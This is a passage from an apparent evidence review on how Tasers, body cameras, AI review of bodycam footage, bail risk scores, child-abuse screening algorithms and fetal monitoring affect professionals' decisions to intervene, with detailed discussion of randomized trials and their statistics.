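That could make a large difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that the qualified officers use force in 6 percent of incidents and everyone else in 4 percent, with or without a Taser. If only the others work the control shifts, the rate there is 4 percent. On a Taser shift, where 40 percent of officers are qualified, the average is 4.8 percent. The trial would then find an increase of 50 percent among carriers and 20 percent overall, even though the Taser had no effect. The distortion would be smaller if qualified officers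 worked some of the control shifts. The example also leaves the colleagues' rate unchanged, so this explanation needs another factor to produce the 19 percent, such as colleagues helping to restrain people whom the carriers had decided to restrain.

Randomization also doesn't rule out the possibility that officers recorded their use of force more fully on Taser shifts. They knew whether they were on a Taser shift, and because their force was testing a controversial weapon, they had good reason to write up every handcuffing. Henstock and Ariel (2017), in *Testing the Effects of Police Body-Born Cameras on Use of Force*, faced a similar problem with officers who wore cameras. No injuries to suspects were recorded, which is consistent with fuller recording but also with a real increase in mild force.

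### Did assaults on officers double?

Knowing who attacked first would be the best way to tell whether officers became bolder or suspects became angrier. The trial's evidence on this is a count of assaults on officers, with six during Taser shifts and three during other shifts. Ariel and colleagues report that assaults doubled, and Ariel describes the increase as significant in a slide presentation.

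Nine assaults are too few to support that. If each assault were equally likely on either kind of shift, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time. The 95 percent range for the ratio runs from about half as many assaults on Taser shifts as on non-Taser shifts to eight times as many. The slides also give rates of 0.4 and 0.2 assaults per 1,000 incidents, but nine assaults in 5,981 incidents is 1.5 per 1,000, so it is unclear what those rates measure.

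The psychologist Arlin Benjamin, who has spent much of his career studying the weapons effect, was also unimpressed. In *Less than lethal weapons effect* (2020), he converted the published estimate into a small standardized effect of 0.176 and pointed out that almost nobody attacked an officer in either condition. (A standardized effect, written d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Even the 0.176 figure relies on the published estimate being as precise as reported.

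Ariel also argued that the police were probably not starting the trouble, because neither complaints nor injuries to suspects increased. There were five complaints on Taser shifts and nine on the others, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about four times in ten, so this difference is no more reliable than the one in assaults. An officer who takes hold of someone a minute earlier than necessary may also well cause neither an injury nor a complaint.

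### The weapons effect in the laboratory

Without the assaults, the case for Ariel's explanation depends mostly on earlier research. In 1967 the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage had people give electric shocks to another person. According to Macmillan's *The Weapons Effect*, participants gave the most shocks when they were angry and there was a gun and a rifle in the room. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the Taser trial, Ariel says researchers have replicated the experiment 78 times.

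The same number appears in the main review of the field, *Effects of weapons on aggressive thoughts, angry feelings, hostile appraisals* (Benjamin et al., 2018), which pooled 78 studies with 7,668 participants. If that is where the figure comes from, it counts studies whether or not they found the effect. *The Weapons Priming Effect, Pt. 2* (Hilgard, 2016) lists three early failures to find it, published between 1971 and 1972. In a 1975 field experiment, drivers honked more at a vehicle that appeared to have a gun in it, but the same researchers could not repeat the finding with a larger sample, and two later field experiments by others also failed.

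A 1990 review by Carlson and colleagues tried to explain the conflict. Studies that used only weapons as the aggressive cue showed almost no effect on average. The review argued that two opposite effects were cancelling out. People who suspected the purpose of the experiment held back when they saw a gun, while unsuspecting people became more aggressive, by a d of about 0.3. Hilgard reanalyzed the data and confirmed the near-zero average, with a d of 0.05 and a 95 percent range from −0.21 to 0.32, but could not reproduce the split between suspicious and unsuspecting participants. The typical group in these experiments had about 11 people, so large differences between results are to be expected.

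The 2018 review at first seemed to confirm the weapons effect. Then Hilgard found that Benjamin had miscoded some of the data. The journal published a warning and later a long correction, which Retraction Watch describes in *Prominent video game-violence researcher loses another paper to retraction* (2018). After the correction, weapons still appeared to make people think more aggressively and see others as more hostile, but Benjamin and colleagues could no longer say conclusively that weapons made people act more aggressively. Pictures of weapons had a larger average effect than real weapons. In a lecture six months later, Ariel still cited the 2017 version as evidence of an increase in aggression.

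Benjamin became skeptical, writing in *The gun may pull the trigger (or not)* (2018) that the evidence on behavior is inconclusive and probably always was. Inconclusive evidence also doesn't show that the effect is absent. When he then grouped the experiments by who had run them, Berkowitz's former students, postdoctoral researchers and coauthors had found a moderate effect, while independent researchers had found essentially none (Benjamin's *Just a quick thought*, 2018). The pattern held when he looked only at people whom the experimenters had provoked, for whom the effect should be strongest (Benjamin's *Revisiting the weapons effect database*, 2019). The results from Berkowitz's associates were also lopsided in a way that suggests studies with null results were not published.

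Even the finding about aggressive thoughts rests almost entirely on experiments from one small circle of researchers, including Benjamin himself. He knows of only one successful replication from outside it, an unpublished master's thesis (*Postscript to the Preceding*, 2024). Other researchers are more confident. A chapter listed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also called *The Weapons Effect*, concludes that seeing a weapon can increase aggression, whether or not the person who sees it has been provoked. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what the corrected review found about behavior.

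The first step in Ariel's account, that a suspect reads an armed officer as hostile, has somewhat better support. Moser and colleagues found in 2025 that people look angrier when they are holding an everyday object that could serve as a weapon, though the research network FORRT's catalog of replications records the overall outcome as mixed (*If looks could kill*). Still, seeing someone as angry is very different from hitting them. London officers also wore a uniform and carried other equipment on every shift, so the Taser added one more sign of force to several that suspects could already see. This evidence is too weak to make suspects' reactions the leading explanation. Bolder officers and a difference in who worked which shifts each seem at least as likely.

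### Would hiding the Taser help?

Ariel and colleagues recommended that officers keep their Tasers out of sight. This would be easy to do, and testing it would help show what caused the extra force. The same officers could work some shifts with a visible Taser, some with a hidden one and some with none. If force fell when the Taser was hidden, suspects must have been reacting to the sight of it; otherwise, the cause would lie with the officers or with how they filled in their reports.

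When the study came out, its coauthor David Lawes, a chief superintendent in the City force, said the force was exploring a change to the Taser's holster or position, and that several other forces wanted to replicate the trial. No test of concealed Tasers or replication of the trial appears to have been published since.

Hiding the Taser could also have a drawback, because police value it as a deterrent. The Police Federation claimed that officers settle 85 percent of Taser incidents nationally by putting the red targeting dot on the person. That figure supports giving a visible warning once an officer has drawn the weapon, which a concealed holster would still allow. It is weak evidence of whether a Taser on the belt calms people or provokes them. Officers do care about the warning. In the College of Policing's *Taser 10 User Handling Trial Report* (2024), 11 of 26 participants commented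 on the new model's flashing light and sound, which replace the visible electric arc, and all 11 doubted that these would deter anyone.

The other remedy that Ariel and colleagues proposed was training, and there is evidence that training can reduce force in general. *The impact of training on use of force by police* reports a trial in which 1,843 officers from one police force took a new national safety course in different weeks, with those still waiting as the comparison group. The course made officers 8.0 to 10.9 percent less likely to use force in a given week. Injuries to civilians also became less likely, and the risk to officers did not rise. Because the course was not specifically about Tasers, the trial can't show whether training would cancel the increase seen in the City of London, but training would work whether or not suspects were reacting to the weapon.

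### Tools that the other party cannot see

The London trial gives some reason to expect hidden software to increase force only if the officers, rather than the sight of the Taser, caused the extra force there. People can't react to a risk score on an officer's screen if they don't know it exists. But an officer who believes a system will warn of danger may approach people more readily even when it has produced no alert, much as a holstered Taser makes a struggle less risky. Colleagues without the software could also be affected if they work alongside someone who has it.

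There is limited laboratory evidence on how a tool changes the person holding it. An early experiment found that people holding a gun were more inclined to report that others had guns. A larger replication, *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, found no such shift, although holding a gun did affect how quickly and accurately people responded. People in these experiments only judged what they saw and did not have to decide whether to approach anyone, which is where a sense of having backup would matter most.

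## Body cameras and the recorded operator

A body-worn camera is a small video and audio recorder that an officer usually wears on the chest or shoulder. It leaves a record that a supervisor or a court may later see, but it gives the officer no new way to use force and no advice about whom to use it on. American police bought cameras quickly in the 2010s, after protests over killings by police. By 2016, 47 percent of the country's general-purpose police agencies had them, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025).

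### How a record changes the decision

A camera can raise or lower the action threshold, depending on which mistakes the officer expects to answer for. Take the officer from the earlier example, with B = 10, H = 8, c = 2 and a threshold of 0.56. If the prospect of footage adds 3 to the expected loss from using force on the wrong person, the threshold rises to 13/21, or 0.62, and the officer uses force less readily. If the prospect of being filmed standing by during a real danger also adds 5 to the expected loss from inaction, the threshold falls to 13/26, or 0.50, and the officer uses force more readily than without the camera.

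Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, conclude from surveys that officers like cameras mainly because footage protects them from frivolous complaints and one-sided accounts. An officer who expects the video to justify using force has less to fear from doing so, so c falls. But officers also have to label, upload and review the video, which typically takes about half an hour of an eight-hour shift, according to Copley, Njoku and Gelembiuk (2025), in *Report on the Madison Police Department Body-Worn Camera Pilot*. To the extent that each new encounter adds to this work, c rises.

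Suspects may behave better on camera too, which would give officers less reason to use force. This can only happen if suspects notice the camera, but Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people did not remember whether the officer had worn one. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021) reports that the existing studies lack the information to test whether awareness of being watched explains their results.

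A camera also makes it riskier for officers to leave force out of a report, so the official counts used in almost every camera study can rise even when officers use less force. Suppose officers use force 100 times and report 60 of those incidents. With cameras, they use force 80 times and report 80 percent of the incidents, or 64. The official count rises by about 7 percent while actual use of force falls by 20 percent.

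### From Rialto to Washington

The first randomized trial of body cameras took place in Rialto, California, where the police department had just over 50 frontline officers. For a year, officers recorded all their encounters with the public on some shifts and wore no cameras on others. They used force about half as often on the camera shifts, and complaints against them fell by 90 percent, according to the summary in *Testing the Effects of Police Body-Born Cameras on Use of Force*. The complaints figure compares the trial year with the year before, so other changes in the department could account for part of the drop. A department that small also has few incidents of force in a year, so a large difference between shifts could more easily arise by chance.

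Trials elsewhere did not, on average, reproduce the result. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel and colleagues, 2016) combined ten randomized trials covering 2,122 officers in eight police departments. It found a standardized effect on force of 0.02, with a 95 percent range from −0.09 to 0.13. Assaults on officers per 1,000 arrests were 14 percent higher when cameras were present, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating crime programs.

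The estimated rise in assaults is three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance than the nine assaults in the City of London Taser trial. Ariel and colleagues have suggested that officers who feel watched become too hesitant to take control of a situation. However, officers may simply report more shoves and kicks when they have them on video. Lum and colleagues thought this bias was probable. Their average across 15 studies is a 15.9 percent increase, with a range from a 5 percent fall to a 41 percent rise.

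*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes the largest trial, which involved 2,224 officers in Washington, DC. Gizmodo reports that 1,189 had cameras and 1,035 did not. The cameras' effects on force, complaints, other police activity and court outcomes were very small and statistically insignificant.

One possible reason is that Washington's police had less misconduct to reduce than other departments, as the Association for Psychological Science's *DC Government Study Finds Body-Worn Cameras Have No Effect* notes. Officers without cameras may also have changed their behavior because colleagues nearby had them, and the official data left out any force that officers did not report. These cautions are reasonable, but they would apply to many departments that buy cameras, and given the Washington result, a police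 chief should not expect to match Rialto's results.

### Stops, arrests and citations

Cameras might affect other kinds of intervention differently from force. In Mesa, Arizona, Ready and Young analyzed nearly 3,700 reports that 100 officers completed after encounters with the public. Officers with cameras made fewer arrests and searched fewer people they stopped, but they issued more citations and started more encounters. According to Lum and colleagues, the officers with cameras carried out about half as many stop-and-frisks and field interviews.

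A careful officer might well behave this way, because a citation has a clear legal basis and is easy to defend on video, whereas the grounds for a frisk are often thin. But the Mesa study is weak evidence that the cameras caused the change. Henstock and Ariel describe the study as randomized, while Lum and colleagues describe a camera group made up partly of volunteers, whom the researchers matched to other officers by race, gender and age. Volunteers may already have policed differently. The officers also reported their own activity, on selected days. When Lum and colleagues removed Mesa from their analysis, the average effect on stop-and-frisks went from a 12 percent fall to a 1 percent rise.

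The Las Vegas trial had a stronger design, in which Sousa, Braga and colleagues recruited 416 volunteer officers and assigned cameras among them at random. Officers with cameras received fewer complaints and filed fewer force reports, as in Rialto, but they also made more arrests and issued more citations. Cameras can evidently make the same officers less ready to use force and more ready to make an arrest. Officers who know a supervisor could watch the video may be less willing to let an offense go with a warning.

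Footage may also influence people who make decisions later. Copley and colleagues, who audited a camera pilot in Madison, Wisconsin, report that in most studies prosecutors brought charges more often when they had video, particularly for minor offenses. In Los Angeles, prosecutors were about 150 percent more likely to file misdemeanor charges in cases with video, though most studies found smaller increases. Cases with video may have been stronger to begin with, and the randomized trial in Washington found no detectable change in court outcomes. But if video does lead to more charges, a city that buys cameras to restrain its police could end up prosecuting more people for minor offenses. Madison's pilot could not show whether video increases charging because the police did not randomize the cameras or measure prosecutors' charging rates.

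### When handcuffs count as force

Henstock and Ariel's trial in Birmingham, England, shows how much a trial's result can depend on what counts as force. Over six months in 2014, 46 officers wore cameras on 215 randomly chosen shifts and went without on another 215. The officers announced that they were recording, and the cameras had a screen that showed people themselves. Compliance was 99 percent. After each arrest, the custody officer at the station talked to both the arresting officer and the arrested person, then recorded what force the arresting officer had used.

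The table gives the number of arrests with each kind of recorded force. Its last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | With cameras | Without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 270 | 320 |
| Any recorded force, including handcuffs | 181 (67%) | 224 (70%) |
| Force beyond handcuffing a compliant person | 56 (21%) | 106 (33%) |
| Only handcuffing a compliant person | 125 (46%) | 118 (37%) |

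If all handcuffing counts as force, cameras made almost no difference to the odds of force during an arrest. If the handcuffing of compliant people is excluded, the odds were about half as high with cameras. Henstock and Ariel estimate that cameras raised the odds of compliant handcuffing by 40 percent, though the 95 percent range runs from a 4 percent fall to a doubling.

They think the simplest explanation for the increase is better reporting. Handcuffing a cooperative person is easy to leave out of the record, and officers and custody staff may have recorded it more diligently once there was video. They also consider that officers on camera may have followed procedure more rigidly, or that cameras may have irritated some suspects, whom officers then handcuffed as a precaution.

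Another possibility is that cameras made suspects calmer, so some arrests that would have involved a struggle ended in ordinary handcuffing instead. Compliant handcuffing would then go up and forcible handcuffing down while the total stayed about the same, which matches the table without any change in reporting. Comparing the footage with the custody records could show how often officers left handcuffing out of the records on camera shifts, but the same check isn't possible for the other shifts because they have no footage.

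The more severe kinds of force, such as batons, irritant spray, Tasers and dogs, made up only 5 percent of the total, so the trial can't show whether cameras affect them. These are the uses of force that people most want cameras to prevent.

Officers also made 50 fewer arrests on camera shifts. Henstock and Ariel attribute this to chance, but if arrests were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. If cameras discouraged some arrests, the rates per arrest understate how much cameras reduced force. Counted per shift, force beyond compliant handcuffing fell by 47 percent, compared with 37 percent per arrest.

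### What the averages hide

Lum and colleagues' review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, covers 30 studies and 116 estimated effects.

| Outcome | Studies | Average change with cameras | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | 26 | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Complaints | 22 | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Assaults on officers and resistance | 15 | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |
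| Arrests | 13 | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Encounters that officers start | 8 | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |

Of these outcomes, only complaints clearly changed. People may complain less because officers behave better, or because people expect the video to count against their complaint. Based on this review, CrimeSolutions rates cameras "Ineffective" at changing force, arrests and four other outcomes. That rating is too strong for force, because the range includes a fall of almost a fifth, which would matter a great deal in a large city.

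The average is also a poor guide to the effect in any one department. The true effects on use of force vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.303 on a logarithmic scale. The central 95 percent of them would therefore range from a fall of about half to a rise of about two-thirds (0.932 × e^(±0.59)). Some of this spread probably comes from differences in reporting.

Jefferys and colleagues' more recent analysis does not change the conclusion much. They combined 18 American studies of efforts to reduce force and complaints, 10 of them about cameras, and found that force fell by an average of 11 percent, with a range from a 25 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. They do not give a separate figure for cameras. In the two studies with volunteer officers, both randomized camera trials, force and complaints combined fell 31 percent. Perhaps volunteers are more willing to keep their cameras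 on, though the difference in results between volunteers and other officers was not statistically clear.

**Officer discretion over recording.** Cameras may affect force differently across departments because the rules for switching them on differ. Ariel and colleagues wanted officers in all ten of their trials to record every encounter, but some commanders let officers choose. Force was more likely to rise with cameras where officers had more choice. Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider set of studies. On average, force fell by 16 percent where officers had little or no discretion and rose by 22 percent where they had a lot, although the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero.

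An officer who controls the camera can record only the encounters that will look good. The officer then keeps the protection that footage offers when force is justified and avoids most of the risk it poses when force is unjustified, which lowers the threshold for using force. Starting to record in the middle of an argument may also provoke the other person.

This account fits the formula well, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Nobody assigned the rules at random, and departments with loose rules may be loosely run in other ways. The two studies with moderate discretion found the largest fall in force, 59 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a steady increase in force from strict rules to loose ones. Lum and colleagues also ran about 30 comparisons of this kind, so one or two would look significant by chance. A separate comparison supports the account, since force fell by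 29 percent in the five studies where officers mostly followed the trial's instructions and rose by 20 percent in the ten where they often did not. But the two comparisons overlap, because some departments had both loose rules and poor compliance.

Body cameras may reduce complaints and force more in departments with serious problems, which have more room to improve. Lum and colleagues compared five agencies with the rest. The five had recently faced outside reform or an official review after an event such as a police shooting. Complaints fell by 38 percent in the five and by 10 percent in the rest, and force fell by 13 percent in the five and by 6 percent in the rest. Neither difference between the groups is statistically clear, and many studies did not describe the department's history.

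Body camera trials can understate the effect of cameras because officers without them often work alongside officers who have them. Suppose cameras reduce force by 20 percent, and half the incidents in the comparison group involve a colleague's camera. Force in the comparison group then falls by 10 percent, and the measured reduction is only 11 percent (80 against 90, where 100 is the level without any cameras). When the same officers alternate between shifts with and without cameras, habits from one kind of shift can carry over to the other.

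Lum and colleagues judged this kind of mixing likely in 24 of the 30 studies. It doesn't appear to hide a large reduction in force, since force fell by an average of 7.3 percent in the four cleaner studies and 6.8 percent in the others. It may hide a reduction in arrests, which fell 20 percent in the three cleaner studies and rose 2 percent in the rest. There are too few clean studies to be confident about either result.

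### Software that reviews the footage

Another reason cameras often change little could be that supervisors watch only a small fraction of the video. Suppose an officer caught using force wrongly faces a penalty of 30. If there is a 1 percent chance that a supervisor sees the video, the expected penalty is 0.3 and the threshold rises only from 0.556 to 0.563. At 10 percent, the expected penalty is 3 and the threshold rises to 0.62.

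AI can now raise that chance considerably. Truleo, a commercial system, transcribes the footage and rates how officers speak to people. The police chief of Alameda, California, calls it an early warning system in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomized trials of AI review in two large American agencies. In one, which was under a consent decree (a legally binding agreement to reform), substandard professionalism fell significantly. In the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more interactions that were highly professional. The results may differ because the second agency had less bad conduct to eliminate.

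In Aurora, Colorado, profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 percent among 220 officers over six months, according to an early summary of results reported in The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The summary omitted whether language also improved in the comparison group, so it does not support the claim by Truleo's chief executive that the findings were "absolutely conclusive proof" that reviewing all footage works, quoted in The Denver Post's *Unprofessionalism declined when Colo. PD used AI to review bodycams* (2024). Aurora had already let its $250,000 contract lapse.

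*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* measured officers' language and use of force in two small Arizona departments, where researchers randomly assigned officers to have Truleo, an AI tool, review their footage or not. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera* reports that the trial included 35 officers in Apache Junction and 55 in Casa Grande and ran for six months in 2024. Officers under AI review received more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes at once.

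The professionalism ratings came from Truleo itself, so officers could have improved them by learning which phrases the software scores highly. Use of force is a better measure, but 35 officers are too few to support a firm conclusion. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent testing of the software's claimed benefits.

AI review can also find interventions that officers never reported. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that when researchers analyzed New York police footage with language models, reviewers could identify over half of the undocumented stops by watching a quarter of the usual video. Watching a random quarter would find about a quarter of them, so the software roughly doubled what reviewers found per hour. If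 officers learn of these checks, they may record more stops without stopping more people.

### Logging decisions made with AI

An employer who gives operators an AI system can also log what the system recommended and what each operator did. No body camera trial tested such a log, and an analyst at a screen faces no suspect who might react to being filmed. Still, the trials suggest some ways the log itself could change operators' decisions.

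The log should start automatically and cover every case. If operators can choose which decisions to record, they can document the defensible ones and protect themselves with little added risk, as officers may have done with cameras. Someone also has to read the log, or operators must at least believe that someone will.

Which entries the reviewers read may matter even more. If they examine only the alerts that operators dismissed, they add to k, the penalty for ignoring the machine, and operators will act more often. Operators will hold back if reviewers examine only interventions that went wrong, because that raises the penalty for acting. Reviewers who sample both dismissed alerts and interventions, including cases where nothing seems to have happened, are less likely to push operators in one direction.

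If an agency introduces an AI system and a new log on the same day, and recorded interventions then rise by 20 percent, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from better record-keeping. Starting the log a few months earlier would give the agency a baseline that already includes the effect of being recorded.

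## Risk scores and alarms in courts, child protection and hospitals

Unlike a Taser or a camera, a risk score can give its user new information, which makes its effect on decisions harder to interpret. Courts, child protection agencies and hospitals are good places to study this effect because researchers there have shown a machine's output to working professionals in some cases, withheld it in others, and followed what happened to the defendants, children and patients.

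A risk score or alarm can help judges, child protection workers and hospital staff better choose whom to act on, so that they intervene about as often as before but with different people. It can also lead them to intervene more often, either because it lowers their threshold for acting or because they fear blame for ignoring it.

### A bail score in Wisconsin

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or must first deposit money as cash bail. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the county experimented with risk scores in even-numbered cases. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Software then recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

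*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the same decisions with the software's recommendations, and its counts show why the overall effect was small. The table gives the number of people who had to post cash bail.

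| Software's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| **All cases** | **238 of 943 (25.2%)** | **243 of 948 (25.6%)** |

The recommendations made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and these effects almost cancelled out. The overall difference was a rise of 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 3.5 points to a rise of 4.3. The software's recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. It recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people, and the judge imposed it on well under that share.

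The trial can also show whether the score helped the judge choose better. Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime on a signature bond. If a smaller share of one group receives a signature bond and then commits a crime, the judge must have given cash bail to more of the risky people in that group. That share was 22.4 percent without the score and 21.3 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy on any of the three risks. The software's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

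*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, reached a similar conclusion. It found modest shifts toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, for example, the share with a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 percent. But the number of days people spent in jail before their cases ended did not change, so looking only at that drop would exaggerate how much harsher the score made the court. Missed court dates and new crimes did not change either. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted behavior poorly in Dane County and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would have behaved differently because of bail.

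The same score could have more influence on judges who know less about the defendant. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where judges make the first bail decision online from written files, without a hearing. In Dane County, by contrast, judges sometimes heard from lawyers about a person's job and family, which gave them reasons to disagree with the score.

### Do judges return to old habits?

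In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, larceny or fraud offenses who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. It did so because legislators wanted to keep a quarter of them out. If someone scored below a cut-off, a box was ticked on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose risk scores fell just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative punishment with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. People on either side of the cut-off pose nearly the same risk, so the recommendation itself must have influenced judges. It may also have spared them paperwork, since they had to justify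 in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and the recommendation brought the alternative punishment within the guidelines.

The score did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison, or for how long on average. Low-risk offenders received lighter sentences and high-risk offenders heavier ones, which should have reduced crime if the score improved judges' choices. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell as a result. Judges also appeared to use the score less as the years passed.

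One reason for the disappointing result is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 15. Judges who treat youth as a reason for mercy may understand the risk correctly but have aims for a sentence besides preventing the next crime. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

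The effect faded much faster in Travis County, Texas, where the courts adopted a risk score all at once. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that bonds requiring no money rose by 6.5 percent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 percent. Neither change lasted more than two months, so a six-week evaluation would have missed the fading.

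Albright estimates that Kentucky's 2011 law as a whole increased lenient bail decisions by about 50 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. But Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the number of people who left jail rose only slightly and that judges gradually went back to their previous habits.

Whether that drift does harm depends on whether the person or the software judges better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, however, the judge did better than the algorithm.

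### Screening reports of child abuse

The strongest evidence that a score can improve decisions without adding interventions comes from a large county in Colorado. There, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave the teams an algorithm's score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

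The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5 percent for a score of 1 and reaches 48 percent for a score of 20. Workers could already look up nearly everything the algorithm used, mostly the family's past contact with the agency. They also had the new allegation, which the algorithm did not use. Teams decided whether to consult the score, and their notes show they did in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

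Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, but the score changed which families they chose. Investigators found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited when the team had no score and on about 11 percent when it had one. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the increase probably reflects which children the teams selected. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate also had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, although this difference was only marginally significant.

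Children's injuries appear to have fallen as a result. Hospital admissions involving an injury dropped by 21 percent, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six components before the trial, but not the combined index. All six moved in the right direction, but Grimon and Mills detected no change in foster care placements or in repeat reports about the same children. The result also depends on investigations being quite effective, because better selection can reduce injuries only if investigations protect children.

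The teams chose better without investigating more of the children with high scores. A child with a high score may already have an open case, so another investigation might add little. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarizing a family's history, which freed the workers to concentrate on what had changed. With a score available, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

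The score also seems to have led teams to investigate some children less often. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. The gap nearly disappeared when they saw it. This finding is tentative because the sample contained only 170 Black children, divided into groups as small as 23.

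The score may have affected workers' willingness to act even though the number of investigations held steady. The agency can't visit every family, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that legal limits, money and time may have kept the total from changing. If additional investigations had required little money or time, a team alarmed by a score of 19 might have added a visit instead of dropping one elsewhere. Grimon and Mills also note that other studies have sometimes found more intervention when decision-makers did not weigh missed cases and false alarms equally. A limited budget forces operators to choose between cases, but many people who receive AI alerts will have no such limit.

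### Monitoring babies during labor

Electronic fetal monitoring is the classic case of a monitoring tool that leads to more intervention. A cardiotocography machine continuously records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions so that staff can spot a baby who is short of oxygen. The older alternative is to listen to the heartbeat at intervals with a trumpet-shaped device or a hand-held ultrasound monitor. Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* combines 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women and mainly compares continuous monitoring with listening at intervals.

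| Outcome | Change with continuous monitoring | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | +63% | +29% to +107% |
| Births with forceps or suction | +15% | +1% to +33% |
| Seizures in newborns | −50% | −69% to −20% |
| Deaths during or soon after labor | −14% | −41% to +23% |
| Cerebral palsy | +75% | −16% to +263% |

Suppose that when staff listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, 100 of every 1,000 women have a caesarean and 2 babies have a seizure. With continuous monitoring, there would be 163 caesareans and 1 seizure, or 63 extra operations for each seizure prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether preventing the seizures spares children lasting harm, which the trials don't establish. Cochrane reports no difference in deaths or cerebral palsy, but its estimates are uncertain enough that there could be an important benefit or harm.

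Most of this evidence is old and of low quality. Staff knew which kind of monitoring each woman had, most of the studies were done before 1994, and a single trial from 1985 with almost 13,000 women dominates the results. Still, AusDoc's *Intermittent auscultation ‘best’ for fetal monitoring in labour* describes a more recent analysis with similar results. Across 33 studies and more than 118,000 patients, listening at intervals often did better than more sophisticated methods.

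Continuous recording could have led to the extra caesareans even if doctors were no readier to operate on the same evidence, because it gives them many more chances to see something worrying. If each observation of a healthy baby has a 1 percent chance of looking abnormal, and the observations are independent, 20 observations will produce at least one false alarm in 18 percent of labors. With 100 observations, the figure rises to 63 percent.

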